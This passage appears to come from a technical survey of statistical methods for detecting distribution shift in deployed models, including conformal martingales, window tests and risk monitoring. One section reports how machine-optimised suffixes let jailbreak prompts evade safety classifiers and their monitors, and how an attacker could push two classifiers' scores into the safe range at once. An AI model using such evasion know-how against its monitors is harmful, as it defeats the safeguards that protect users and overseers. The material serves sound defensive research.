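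The simpler monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample. Leong ran this monitor on 50 normal streams, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values. The martingale multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(score − μ₀), where μ₀ is the average normal score and λ depends on past scores.

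The martingale detected every shift in 120 streams and raised no false alarms in 40 normal streams. With the same 500 reference scores, the KS monitor detected shifts faster, after an average of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the martingale. The KS monitor was faster in eight of the 12 pairings of classifier and shift, and the martingale was faster in four.

An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage for the martingale when only some of the new prompts were shifted. Leong withdrew that claim after finding that the martingale had used 500 reference scores and the KS monitor only 100. The table shows the corrected comparison for one classifier. The share of shifted prompts rose over the course of 50 prompts to the level in the first column.

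| Final share of shifted prompts | Martingale, mean delay | KS with the same 500 scores, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 122.6 | 71.5 |
| 50% | 83.9 | 60.9 |
| 100% | 54.2 | 45.1 |

The KS monitor detected four of ten streams at the 30% level with 100 reference scores, and all ten with 500. The apparent difference between methods was therefore due to a difference in reference data.

The KS monitor is faster but has a weaker guarantee. Its threshold is meant to limit false alarms only over streams about as long as the calibration streams, whereas a valid martingale must reserve part of its 5% false-alarm allowance for later because its guarantee covers an endless stream. In Leong's main experiment, with 800 runs, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low because the normal streams used to measure them overlap with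 the ones used for calibration.

The martingale's guarantee was not exact either, because μ₀ was an estimate. In Leong's simulations with streams of 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when μ₀ was known and up to 4.5% when it was estimated from 500 scores. On longer streams, the error in μ₀ would keep producing gains, so the false-alarm rate would continue to rise.

Leong also tried a martingale on p-values from a fixed reference sample. It starts a new power bet at every prompt, keeps the latest 50 running, and raises the alarm when any of them reaches 1,000. With the same settings for every classifier, it raised false alarms in at most 1% of normal streams, but sharing settings greatly reduced its power on the two language models, whose normal scores vary widely. When 20% of prompts were shifted, it detected the shift in 13% of streams for Llama Guard and 30% for ShieldGemma,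 compared with 97% and 100% for the KS monitor. Leong acknowledges that the martingale's formal bound covers only 50 prompts and does not account for the dependence that comes from reusing the reference sample.

### Rare shifted prompts and evasive attacks

A short window discards old evidence, which should matter when shifted inputs are rare. Leong tested this in a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts. The other two monitors were CUSUM and EWMA, a moving average that gives older scores exponentially less weight. The second column gives the lowest share at which each monitor detected the shift in at least 80% of streams.

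| Monitor | Lowest share detected | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, latest 100 scores | 20% | 365 | 1,421 |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 | 88 |
| EWMA | 4% | 917 | 97 |

At a 12% share, the KS monitor also missed 45% of the streams. Adding up evidence clearly helped, but the exact figures deserve little weight because the scores came from a fitted normal distribution, every monitor started exactly when the shift did, and Leong tested no share below 4%. One martingale in the simulation detected nothing at any share, but it bet only on unusually low scores, and the shift raised them. Its failure therefore doesn't show how a martingale that bets on unusually high scores would perform.

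The delay depended more on the score and the kind of shift than on the choice between KS and betting. In the main experiment, which used the same KS monitor throughout, average delays ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on prompts rewritten in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Which classifier gave the shorter delay also depended on the shift. For paraphrases, the delay was 28.4 prompts with DeBERTa and 69.6 with Llama Guard, but for harmful prompts ending in a machine-optimised string of characters, the delays were 36.5 and 27.9.

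Some of those strings made DeBERTa give harmful prompts very low scores. Leong ran a KS monitor on DeBERTa's scores for a stream of 22 such prompts, and the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The low scores looked like those of harmless prompts, so a martingale on the same scores would have had little evidence of a shift.

A threshold on the disagreement between two classifiers did much better. Leong compared DeBERTa's score for each prompt with another classifier's and flagged the prompt if the disagreement exceeded the 95th percentile for clean prompts. In a separate set of 49 attacks that DeBERTa scored as safe, this method flagged 37 when the second classifier was Llama Guard and 46 when it was the other small classifier. An attacker with full access to both models can try to move both scores into the safe range at once. In a test on two related DeBERTa models, 11 of 20 prompts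 ended with both scores in that range, though some had started there.

Ordinary variety in the traffic can also set off a monitor. When Leong replaced the uniform set of harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, code and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A martingale whose reference sample lacked such prompts would have the same problem, because the stream really would differ from the reference.

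### CODiT and the driving recordings

CODiT judges each window of video frames separately, so it does not accumulate evidence across windows. Two of the detectors Kaur and colleagues compared it with use the martingale formula: the autoencoder detector of Cai and Koutsoukos and the β-autoencoder of Ramakrishna and colleagues. The β-autoencoder scores each frame by how far the frame's code is from a normal distribution.

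Kaur and colleagues measured detection delay as well as AUROC on the same simulated drives. The table gives the delay, in windows, at the threshold where each detector accepted 95% of normal windows.

| Change | Autoencoder martingale | β-autoencoder martingale | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Not available | 0.15 | 5.33 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 33.05 | 19.65 | 5.37 | 0 |
| Snow | Not available | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
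| Night | 72.80 | 4.07 | 85.4 | 1.41 |

These delays are not comparable with those of a martingale at α = 0.05, because every detector in the table flags one normal window in 20. A detector that flagged each window independently with probability 5% would go 19 windows on average before its first flag. The β-autoencoder's delay of 19.65 windows in fog is about what such random flagging would give, which fits its AUROC of 0.41.

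The two martingale detectors performed very differently in rain, with AUROCs of 0.536 for the autoencoder and 0.921 for the β-autoencoder. Optical flow reached 0.842 and CODiT 0.997. The two martingale detectors also combine their p-values differently, so their choice of score may not explain the whole gap. But the autoencoder's score failed to separate rain from clear weather, and the martingale formula clearly did not correct that.

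Kaur and colleagues also checked how often the three conformal detectors flag normal windows, using five random splits of the recordings. CODiT's average rate stayed close to the chosen level. The autoencoder's rate was far below it, and the β-autoencoder's rate varied more across splits as the level rose. The reference sample for this check contained all the roughly 2,800 overlapping windows from 27 drives, so the formal guarantee did not apply even to CODiT.

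A skidding car or a frozen video can look normal in every frame, so a threshold or a martingale on single-frame scores can miss it. On real videos of skidding cars, CODiT's AUROC was between 0.848 and 0.877 when its network had learned to recognise three ways of altering a clip's timing, and 0.908 when it had learned five.

In a test on walking patterns, with patients as the OOD group, CODiT reached an AUROC of 0.942 for Huntington's disease and 0.854 for Parkinson's. A standard one-class classifier using the correlation between successive measurements reached 0.770 and 0.741. CODiT did worse than the classifier on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, at 0.686 compared with 0.783. The test set had only five healthy people, so these figures are rough.

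A later extension of CODiT, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), tests a whole recording of any length by merging the p-values of overlapping windows into one. One way to merge them is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. The merged p-value is valid however the windows depend on each other, provided that each window's p-value is valid by itself. This is a reasonable alternative to a martingale for a finished recording, but repeating the merged test after every new window of a live stream would bring back the problem of peeking.

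### Why published figures are hard to compare

Martingale papers and OOD benchmarks mostly use different test streams. In the main experiments on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, every image after the change is corrupted, which is the easiest case for a method that accumulates evidence. OOD benchmarks mix in-distribution and OOD inputs, and the detector has to separate them. Gungor and colleagues, for example, test time-series detectors on an even mixture of known and new classes.

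The martingale's delay depends on the share of foreign inputs, but AUROC does not. For a small linear bet, the delay grows with the inverse square of that share, so cutting the share to a tenth makes the delay 100 times as long. With an AUROC of 0.95 and the same score and type of bet, the delay is five or six inputs on a fully shifted stream and 25,000 when 1% of inputs are foreign. This range can't be determined from a benchmark's AUROC alone or from a delay on a corrupted stream alone.

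The number of normal inputs before the shift also affects how quickly a martingale test detects it. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, the conditional martingale's median delay is about nine times as long when 4,000 normal inputs come first. A threshold detector's chance of catching an input is the same at any point in the stream, so a benchmark for threshold detectors doesn't need to vary the number of normal inputs before the shift.

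Gungor and colleagues complain that papers on time-series detection, including the one on CODiT, hardly compare their methods with general-purpose OOD scores. The driving results support this, since none of the methods compared with CODiT there is a standard classifier score such as MSP or energy. They also complain that such papers take OOD data from unrelated datasets. This applies less to CODiT, because its foggy drives are edited versions of the normal test drives, and its patients and healthy walkers come from one dataset.

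A direct comparison would run both methods on the same streams, with the same score and reference sample. It would set them to the same chance of a false alarm over the same period and vary the share of foreign inputs from 1% to 100%. Leong's experiments come closest, but they compare martingales mainly with window tests. The table therefore combines the worked examples with the experiments and includes the window test as a third option.

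| | Score threshold | Martingale | Window test, such as KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Is this input unusual? | Has the distribution behind the stream changed? | Do the latest inputs differ from the reference sample? |
| Guarantee | With conformal p-values, a limit on the false-positive rate per input | With valid bets, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm | Usually only a measured false-alarm rate for streams of a tested length |
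| Data needed | A score and a reference sample; at least 99 reference scores to flag anything at the 1% level | A score, a reference sample and normal inputs that are exchangeable with it; about 340 reference scores or more for an AUROC of 0.55 | A score, a reference sample and enough normal streams to set the threshold |
| Delay | None for the inputs it catches | At least five inputs with a linear bet; about 200 if all inputs are shifted and the AUROC is 0.55; from 780 to 25,000 in the examples with 1% foreign inputs | 27.5 prompts on average in Leong's comparison, where the martingale took 35.7 |
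| Blind spots | Foreign inputs with ordinary scores; weak shifts that affect every input slightly | Isolated foreign inputs; shifts that do not suit the bet; any change that leaves the scores' distribution as it was | Rare foreign inputs, which the rest of the window dilutes; any change that leaves the scores' distribution as it was |

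## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones and acting on an alarm

A martingale alarm shows that a stream has changed, but the model may still work as well as before. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas object to raising an alarm for every change, because many shifts are harmless and needless alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. In one of their examples, a classifier separates two groups of points that hardly overlap, and the share of points in one group falls from 70% to 30%. A test for any change should detect this, but the classifier's error rate rises only from about 2% to 3%. The monitors in Leong's study of safety classifiers also could not show whether a change had made the model worse.

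Scoring each input by its prediction error only partly separates harmful shifts from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal martingales with such a score on two slow drifts, in each of which the share of one class rose by 35 percentage points. The classifier's error rate averaged about 13% in one drift, roughly the same as on the original data, and about 24% in the other, yet the martingales behaved similarly. They compared each input with the earlier part of the same stream, which was already drifting in both cases. A reference sample of original data would probably have made the harmful drift stand out, but the wealth still would not have measured how much accuracy the model had lost.

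### Testing for a rise in risk

A model's risk is its expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the risk has risen by more than a tolerance ε.

1. Before deployment, measure the losses on labelled in-distribution examples and compute an upper bound U on the original risk. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
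2. During deployment, update a lower bound Lₜ on the current risk whenever a new label arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ₂, all these lower bounds hold, however long the monitor runs.
3. Raise the alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the risk has not risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. The false-alarm probability is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂.

We can compute the lower bound by betting. For every possible risk m, a gambler bets that the true risk is higher than m and multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ(loss − m) after each label. If the true risk is m or less, the wealth reaches 1/δ₂ with probability at most δ₂. The lower bound is the smallest m for which the wealth has not yet reached 1/δ₂. The alarm still comes from a martingale, but the gambler now bets on losses and so gains nothing from a harmless shift.

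Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% on 1,000 labelled examples, and the upper bound adds 2.5 percentage points for sampling error. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound has to exceed 17.5%. If the error rate rises to 30% at deployment and δ₂ is 0.025, a gambler who knows the new rate needs about 80 labels. If it rises only to 20%, the gambler needs about 1,800. Although that rise is twice the tolerance, the allowance for sampling error takes up half of the five points beyond the tolerance.

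The paper's image experiments show that a shift's appearance is a poor predictor of its harm. In MNIST-C, a set of distorted handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image looks like one of the mildest distortions. With a tolerance of 10%, it was the only distortion tested that consistently raised the alarm, and five retrained networks gave the same result. On CIFAR-10-C, the model produced sets of possible labels meant to miss the true label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm.

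### Harm that starts late

The betting bound assumes that the risk stays constant during deployment. If the risk drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average risk since deployment began. This bound requires the inputs to be independent but allows their distribution to keep changing.

This average reacts slowly after a long period of low error. If a model makes 10% errors on its first 10,000 inputs and 30% afterwards, the average passes 15% only after about another 3,300 inputs. Collecting enough evidence to prove the rise takes longer still.

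*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) avoids this by also reading the losses backwards from the latest one. The method computes an upper bound on the risk from the start of the stream and a lower bound from its end, and raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one. If the normal period was long enough to measure the original risk, the limit on the expected delay does not keep growing with the length of that period. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the rise in risk, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In exchange, the method guarantees an average run length (the mean number of inputs before a false alarm) of at least about 1/(2α), or 500 for α = 0.001, instead of a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

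### Filling in missing labels

These tests need a true label to compute each loss. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by using another model to predict the missing ones. They then use a few true labels to correct for the error in those predictions.

For example, suppose the guessed labels imply an error rate of 12% on a large unlabelled sample. On 100 inputs that also have true labels, the monitored model makes 15 errors according to the true labels and 10 according to the guesses. The guesses understate the error rate by five points there, so the estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%. This estimate is correct on average however bad the guesses are. If the guesses are good, it also varies less than an estimate from the 100 true labels alone, which allows a tighter lower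 bound. The method uses earlier data to adjust how much it relies on the guesses.

The inputs with true labels must be a random sample of the stream. If they come only from customers who complain, the correction will be wrong.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. In the first experiment, the noise in CIFAR-10 images gradually increased, and the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the test that used only true labels. In the second, a small language model began to receive harder questions, and the risk passed its limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels did so at about step 530. When GPT-4.1, the strongest of the tested models, supplied the guesses, the new method's alarm came at step 450 on average.

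The savings are therefore modest unless the labelling model is much better than the one it monitors. These experiments also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, so a stricter monitor would need more labels.

### Monitoring calibration

A model can become overconfident without making more errors. This matters if people use its probabilities to make decisions, such as how much stock to order. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) monitors models that predict a full probability distribution for each outcome. When the outcome arrives, the method records its position in the predicted distribution, such as 0.9 for an outcome at the 90th percentile. These positions are uniformly distributed if the model is calibrated, but too many fall near 0 and 1 if it is overconfident.

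The monitor, called PITMonitor, ranks each position among all earlier ones. It bets on the resulting p-values with a histogram and divides its starting money among all possible start times. It therefore tests whether calibration has changed, so a model that has been overconfident since its first day will not set off the alarm, but an improvement in calibration can. A change in the mix of inputs can also set it off if the model is overconfident for only some kinds of input, but leaves the positions uniform if the model is calibrated for every kind.

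Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams for each type of drift. Each stream had 2,500 normal examples followed by 2,500 drifting ones. The table compares PITMonitor with ADWIN, an older method that tests for changes within a window of adjustable length.

| Drift | PITMonitor, mean delay | ADWIN, mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
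| Spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and ADWIN in 0.9%. Both detected the drift in all the others. ADWIN did better on this benchmark, but its guarantee covers only one window at a time, so its false alarms can add up over a longer deployment. PITMonitor's reference grows over time, which weakens the evidence from a drift that begins gradually.

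### When labels come late or never

Monitoring inputs is useful because many deployed models get no timely labels. A bank may not learn for years whether a borrower will repay a loan, and a braking system cannot wait for someone to measure the true distance in every camera image. Zhang and colleagues write that labels for deployed models are often scarce and costly. An input monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the inputs have changed enough, possibly before anyone knows whether the predictions are wrong.

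An example from Podkopaev and Ramdas shows why monitoring inputs can be useful. The training data consist of a central cluster and one third of a ring around it, and a straight line separates the two classes almost perfectly. During deployment, points arrive from the whole ring, and the line misclassifies roughly a third of all points. The relationship between position and class has not changed, but the model learned a shortcut that works on only part of the ring. An input monitor could detect the new points without labels.

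A monitor that sees only the inputs cannot detect a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same. For example, if a new disease produces the same symptoms as an old one, only diagnoses can reveal that the model is now wrong. Some methods estimate the risk from unlabelled inputs alone, but they have to assume that the model's confidence is reliable, which is hard to check after a shift. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a monitor of this kind did not raise an alarm before the stream ended.

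An operator with a small labelling budget can combine the two approaches by waiting for an input alarm before paying for labels. The operator then runs a risk test on a random sample of later inputs to check whether the shift is harmful. This saves money while nothing changes, but it misses harm that leaves the inputs unchanged, so some routine labelling is still necessary.

### Reweighting the reference sample

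A covariate shift changes the inputs but not their relationship to the correct answers, while a concept shift changes that relationship. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reference sample so that its martingale reacts to severe covariate shifts and to concept shifts, but not to mild covariate shifts.

Each reference example gets a weight proportional to g(x)/f(x), where f and g are the densities of the inputs before and after the shift. The p-value is the weighted share of reference scores above the new score, with ties broken at random as before.

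Suppose a hospital's reference sample contains 50 younger and 50 older patients, and the model's errors are always larger for the older ones. If 90% of later patients are young, most errors are small compared with the reference. The average p-value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which can make an ordinary martingale grow. Weighting each younger reference patient by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each older one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 returns the average p-value to 0.5, so the harmless change in age no longer makes the martingale grow.

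The densities are unknown, so the method starts by monitoring the inputs alone with a second martingale. When this martingale grows large enough, the method trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and estimates the weights from its output. It also uses the two martingales together to diagnose the shift.

| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No shift detected |
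| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, which the weights absorb |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe to absorb |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

If both kinds of shift occur together, both martingales can grow, but the table lists only the covariate shift as the cause. A slow input martingale can lead to the opposite mistake of missing the covariate shift. The weighted martingale also needs labels, because the main experiments score each example by its prediction error.

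Prinster and colleagues tested mild covariate shifts on medical expenditure data. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, yet an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted version did not. On CIFAR-10 images, the weighted version raised no alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly too bright or when 60% had a moderate brightness change, but it did when 70% had the most severe change. Whether the 60% case deserved an alarm depends on how much accuracy the operator is willing to lose, and the method has no setting for this.

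For concept shifts, they compared their martingale with the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using a tolerance of zero and a false-alarm limit of 1%. The table gives the average delay over 200 runs.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

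The weights barely slowed detection. The risk test was three to five times slower, but its task was harder. It had to show that intervals missed the true value more often, using only whether each interval missed, while the martingales used the size of every error. The gap was much smaller when the methods instead guaranteed an average run length of 20,000. On the bike data, the delays were then 156 for the weighted method and 154 for the risk-based one.

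The guarantee has practical weaknesses. Its null hypothesis assumes that the weights are correct, so a poor estimate after a harmless shift can cause an alarm that formally counts as correct. Once the weighting starts, the method also uses a fixed reference without correcting for the dependence this causes, so Ville's bound no longer strictly applies. The first versions of the paper also claimed independence for a growing reference under overly broad conditions. Prinster and colleagues found the gap while reviewing the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and added the missing condition, which correct weights for a covariate shift satisfy.

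The same correction can hide harm. If a hospital starts treating more older patients, and the model makes large errors on them, the weights can make those errors look normal. The martingale can then stay low, because the relationship between inputs and answers has not changed, while the hospital's overall error rate rises. An operator who cares about the total number of errors also needs a risk test.

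### Using several martingales to find the cause

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run recency prediction on several quantities at once. Their main example is the taxiing aircraft, which uses camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline and its heading. A noisy camera changes the images but should not change the aircraft's path, whereas a new airport changes both. One martingale therefore monitors the images and another monitors the estimated positions, and the first to reach 100 determines the diagnosis.

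The right remedy is to replace the camera if it is faulty, and to retrain the model with more weight on recent images if the airport is new. The table gives the mean squared error of the position estimates after each action. The error was 0.17 before the shift.

| Action | Noisy camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain with equal weight on all images | 0.549 | 0.430 |
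| Apply the remedy for the other fault | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Apply the correct remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

A correct diagnosis made a large difference here. Replacing a working camera at a new airport barely helped, and retraining on noisy images left more than twice as much error as installing a new camera.

In a longer simulation, shifts arrived about every 100 steps on average. Acting on the alarms resulted in no crashes, while there were 5.6 crashes on average with maintenance every 100 steps. Maintenance every 50 steps gave a lower average error than acting on the alarms (0.248 compared with 0.281), but there were still 3.8 crashes on average because some shifts came soon after maintenance.

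The diagnosis depends on which martingale grows fastest, and a single fault can make several grow. When Hindy and colleagues added a third monitor for brightness, it detected a brightness change first in 89% of runs. In the other 11%, the camera monitor was first, so the operator would have replaced a healthy sensor. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but not the chance of a wrong diagnosis. A fault that nobody planned for will also get one of the existing labels. Extra monitors also add false alarms. Three martingales with a threshold of 100 have a combined false-alarm probability of up to 3%, and keeping the total at 1% requires a threshold of 300 for each.

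### Retraining after an alarm

Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining the model after an alarm. To do this well, the operator needs to know when the shift began, because examples from before the shift can dilute the new training data, and using only examples that arrive after the alarm discards the ones that triggered it.

Farran estimates where the drift starts by trying every split of the stream and choosing the one after which the p-values look least uniform. In the simulations, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 examples for sudden drift and 6.8 for gradual drift. For the drift that spread in three steps, the average error was 1,839 examples, because the method usually picked the strongest step instead of the first.

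A retrained model needs a new martingale and a new reference sample. If each new martingale has a false-alarm probability of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm over many retrainings can be much higher. An operator who wants a 5% limit for the whole deployment has to divide it among the martingales, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on.

### Changing the model until the shift disappears

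The bets can also guide continuous updates to a classifier without labels. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) adjust the classifier after every image so that the entropies of its predictions return to their original distribution. Many earlier methods reduce the entropy instead, which can make the classifier so overconfident that it assigns every image to the same class.

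1. Before deployment, record the original classifier's entropies on normal images.
2. For each new image, find the placement u of its entropy among the recorded ones. Bet with the factor 1 + η(u − ½), where η depends on earlier images.
3. Treat the bet as a density that describes where the new entropies fall. Its cumulative distribution function is Q(u) = u − (η/2) × u(1 − u).
4. Slightly change the classifier so that the entropy of this image moves towards the recorded entropy with placement Q(u).

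If entropies have risen and η is 1, an image with a placement of 0.9 gets a target of 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855, so the classifier should become slightly more confident about it. If the bet matches the new entropies exactly, the targets have the same distribution as the original entropies. Without a shift, η stays near 0 and the classifier hardly changes.

The table gives two classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over 15 corruptions. TENT, EATA and SAR are earlier methods that reduce entropy.

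| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| TENT | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| Entropy matching | 67.4% | 38.9% |

Entropy matching helped both classifiers, though its lead over EATA on ResNet-50 was negligible. On normal ImageNet images, it kept the original accuracy and changed the classifier less than the other methods did.

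Adaptation removes the signal that the martingale bets on, so it also limits the martingale's growth. Low wealth then means that the entropies look normal, not that the predictions are correct. The adapted ResNet-50 still misclassified 61% of the corrupted images, although Bar and colleagues show a case in which its entropies nearly matched the original ones. The method also assumes that new images are altered versions of familiar ones. If they show foreign objects, adaptation can make the classifier more confident about labels that cannot be right. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in how common each class is can also trigger adaptation.

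Running a second martingale on a frozen copy of the original classifier avoids part of this problem. Adaptation cannot affect the frozen copy's scores, so the second martingale continues to show that the inputs have changed. Labels are still needed to tell whether the adapted classifier handles the changed inputs well.

### Training features that show no shift

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) applies the same idea to training. The method learns features that are useful for the task but on which a conformal martingale detects no shift across the training data. If the background of the training images changes over time while the shape of the objects does not, this pushes the network to rely on shape. The network may then work better on images with new backgrounds.

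A monitor that uses these features will be less sensitive to whatever the training removed. Suppose a robot's training data include gradual changes in lighting, and training makes its features insensitive to them. This is useful in a dim room, but in near darkness the camera may no longer show obstacles, and a martingale on the features could miss the change. An operator can guard against this by running the monitor on the raw images, or on features from a separate network that was not part of that training.
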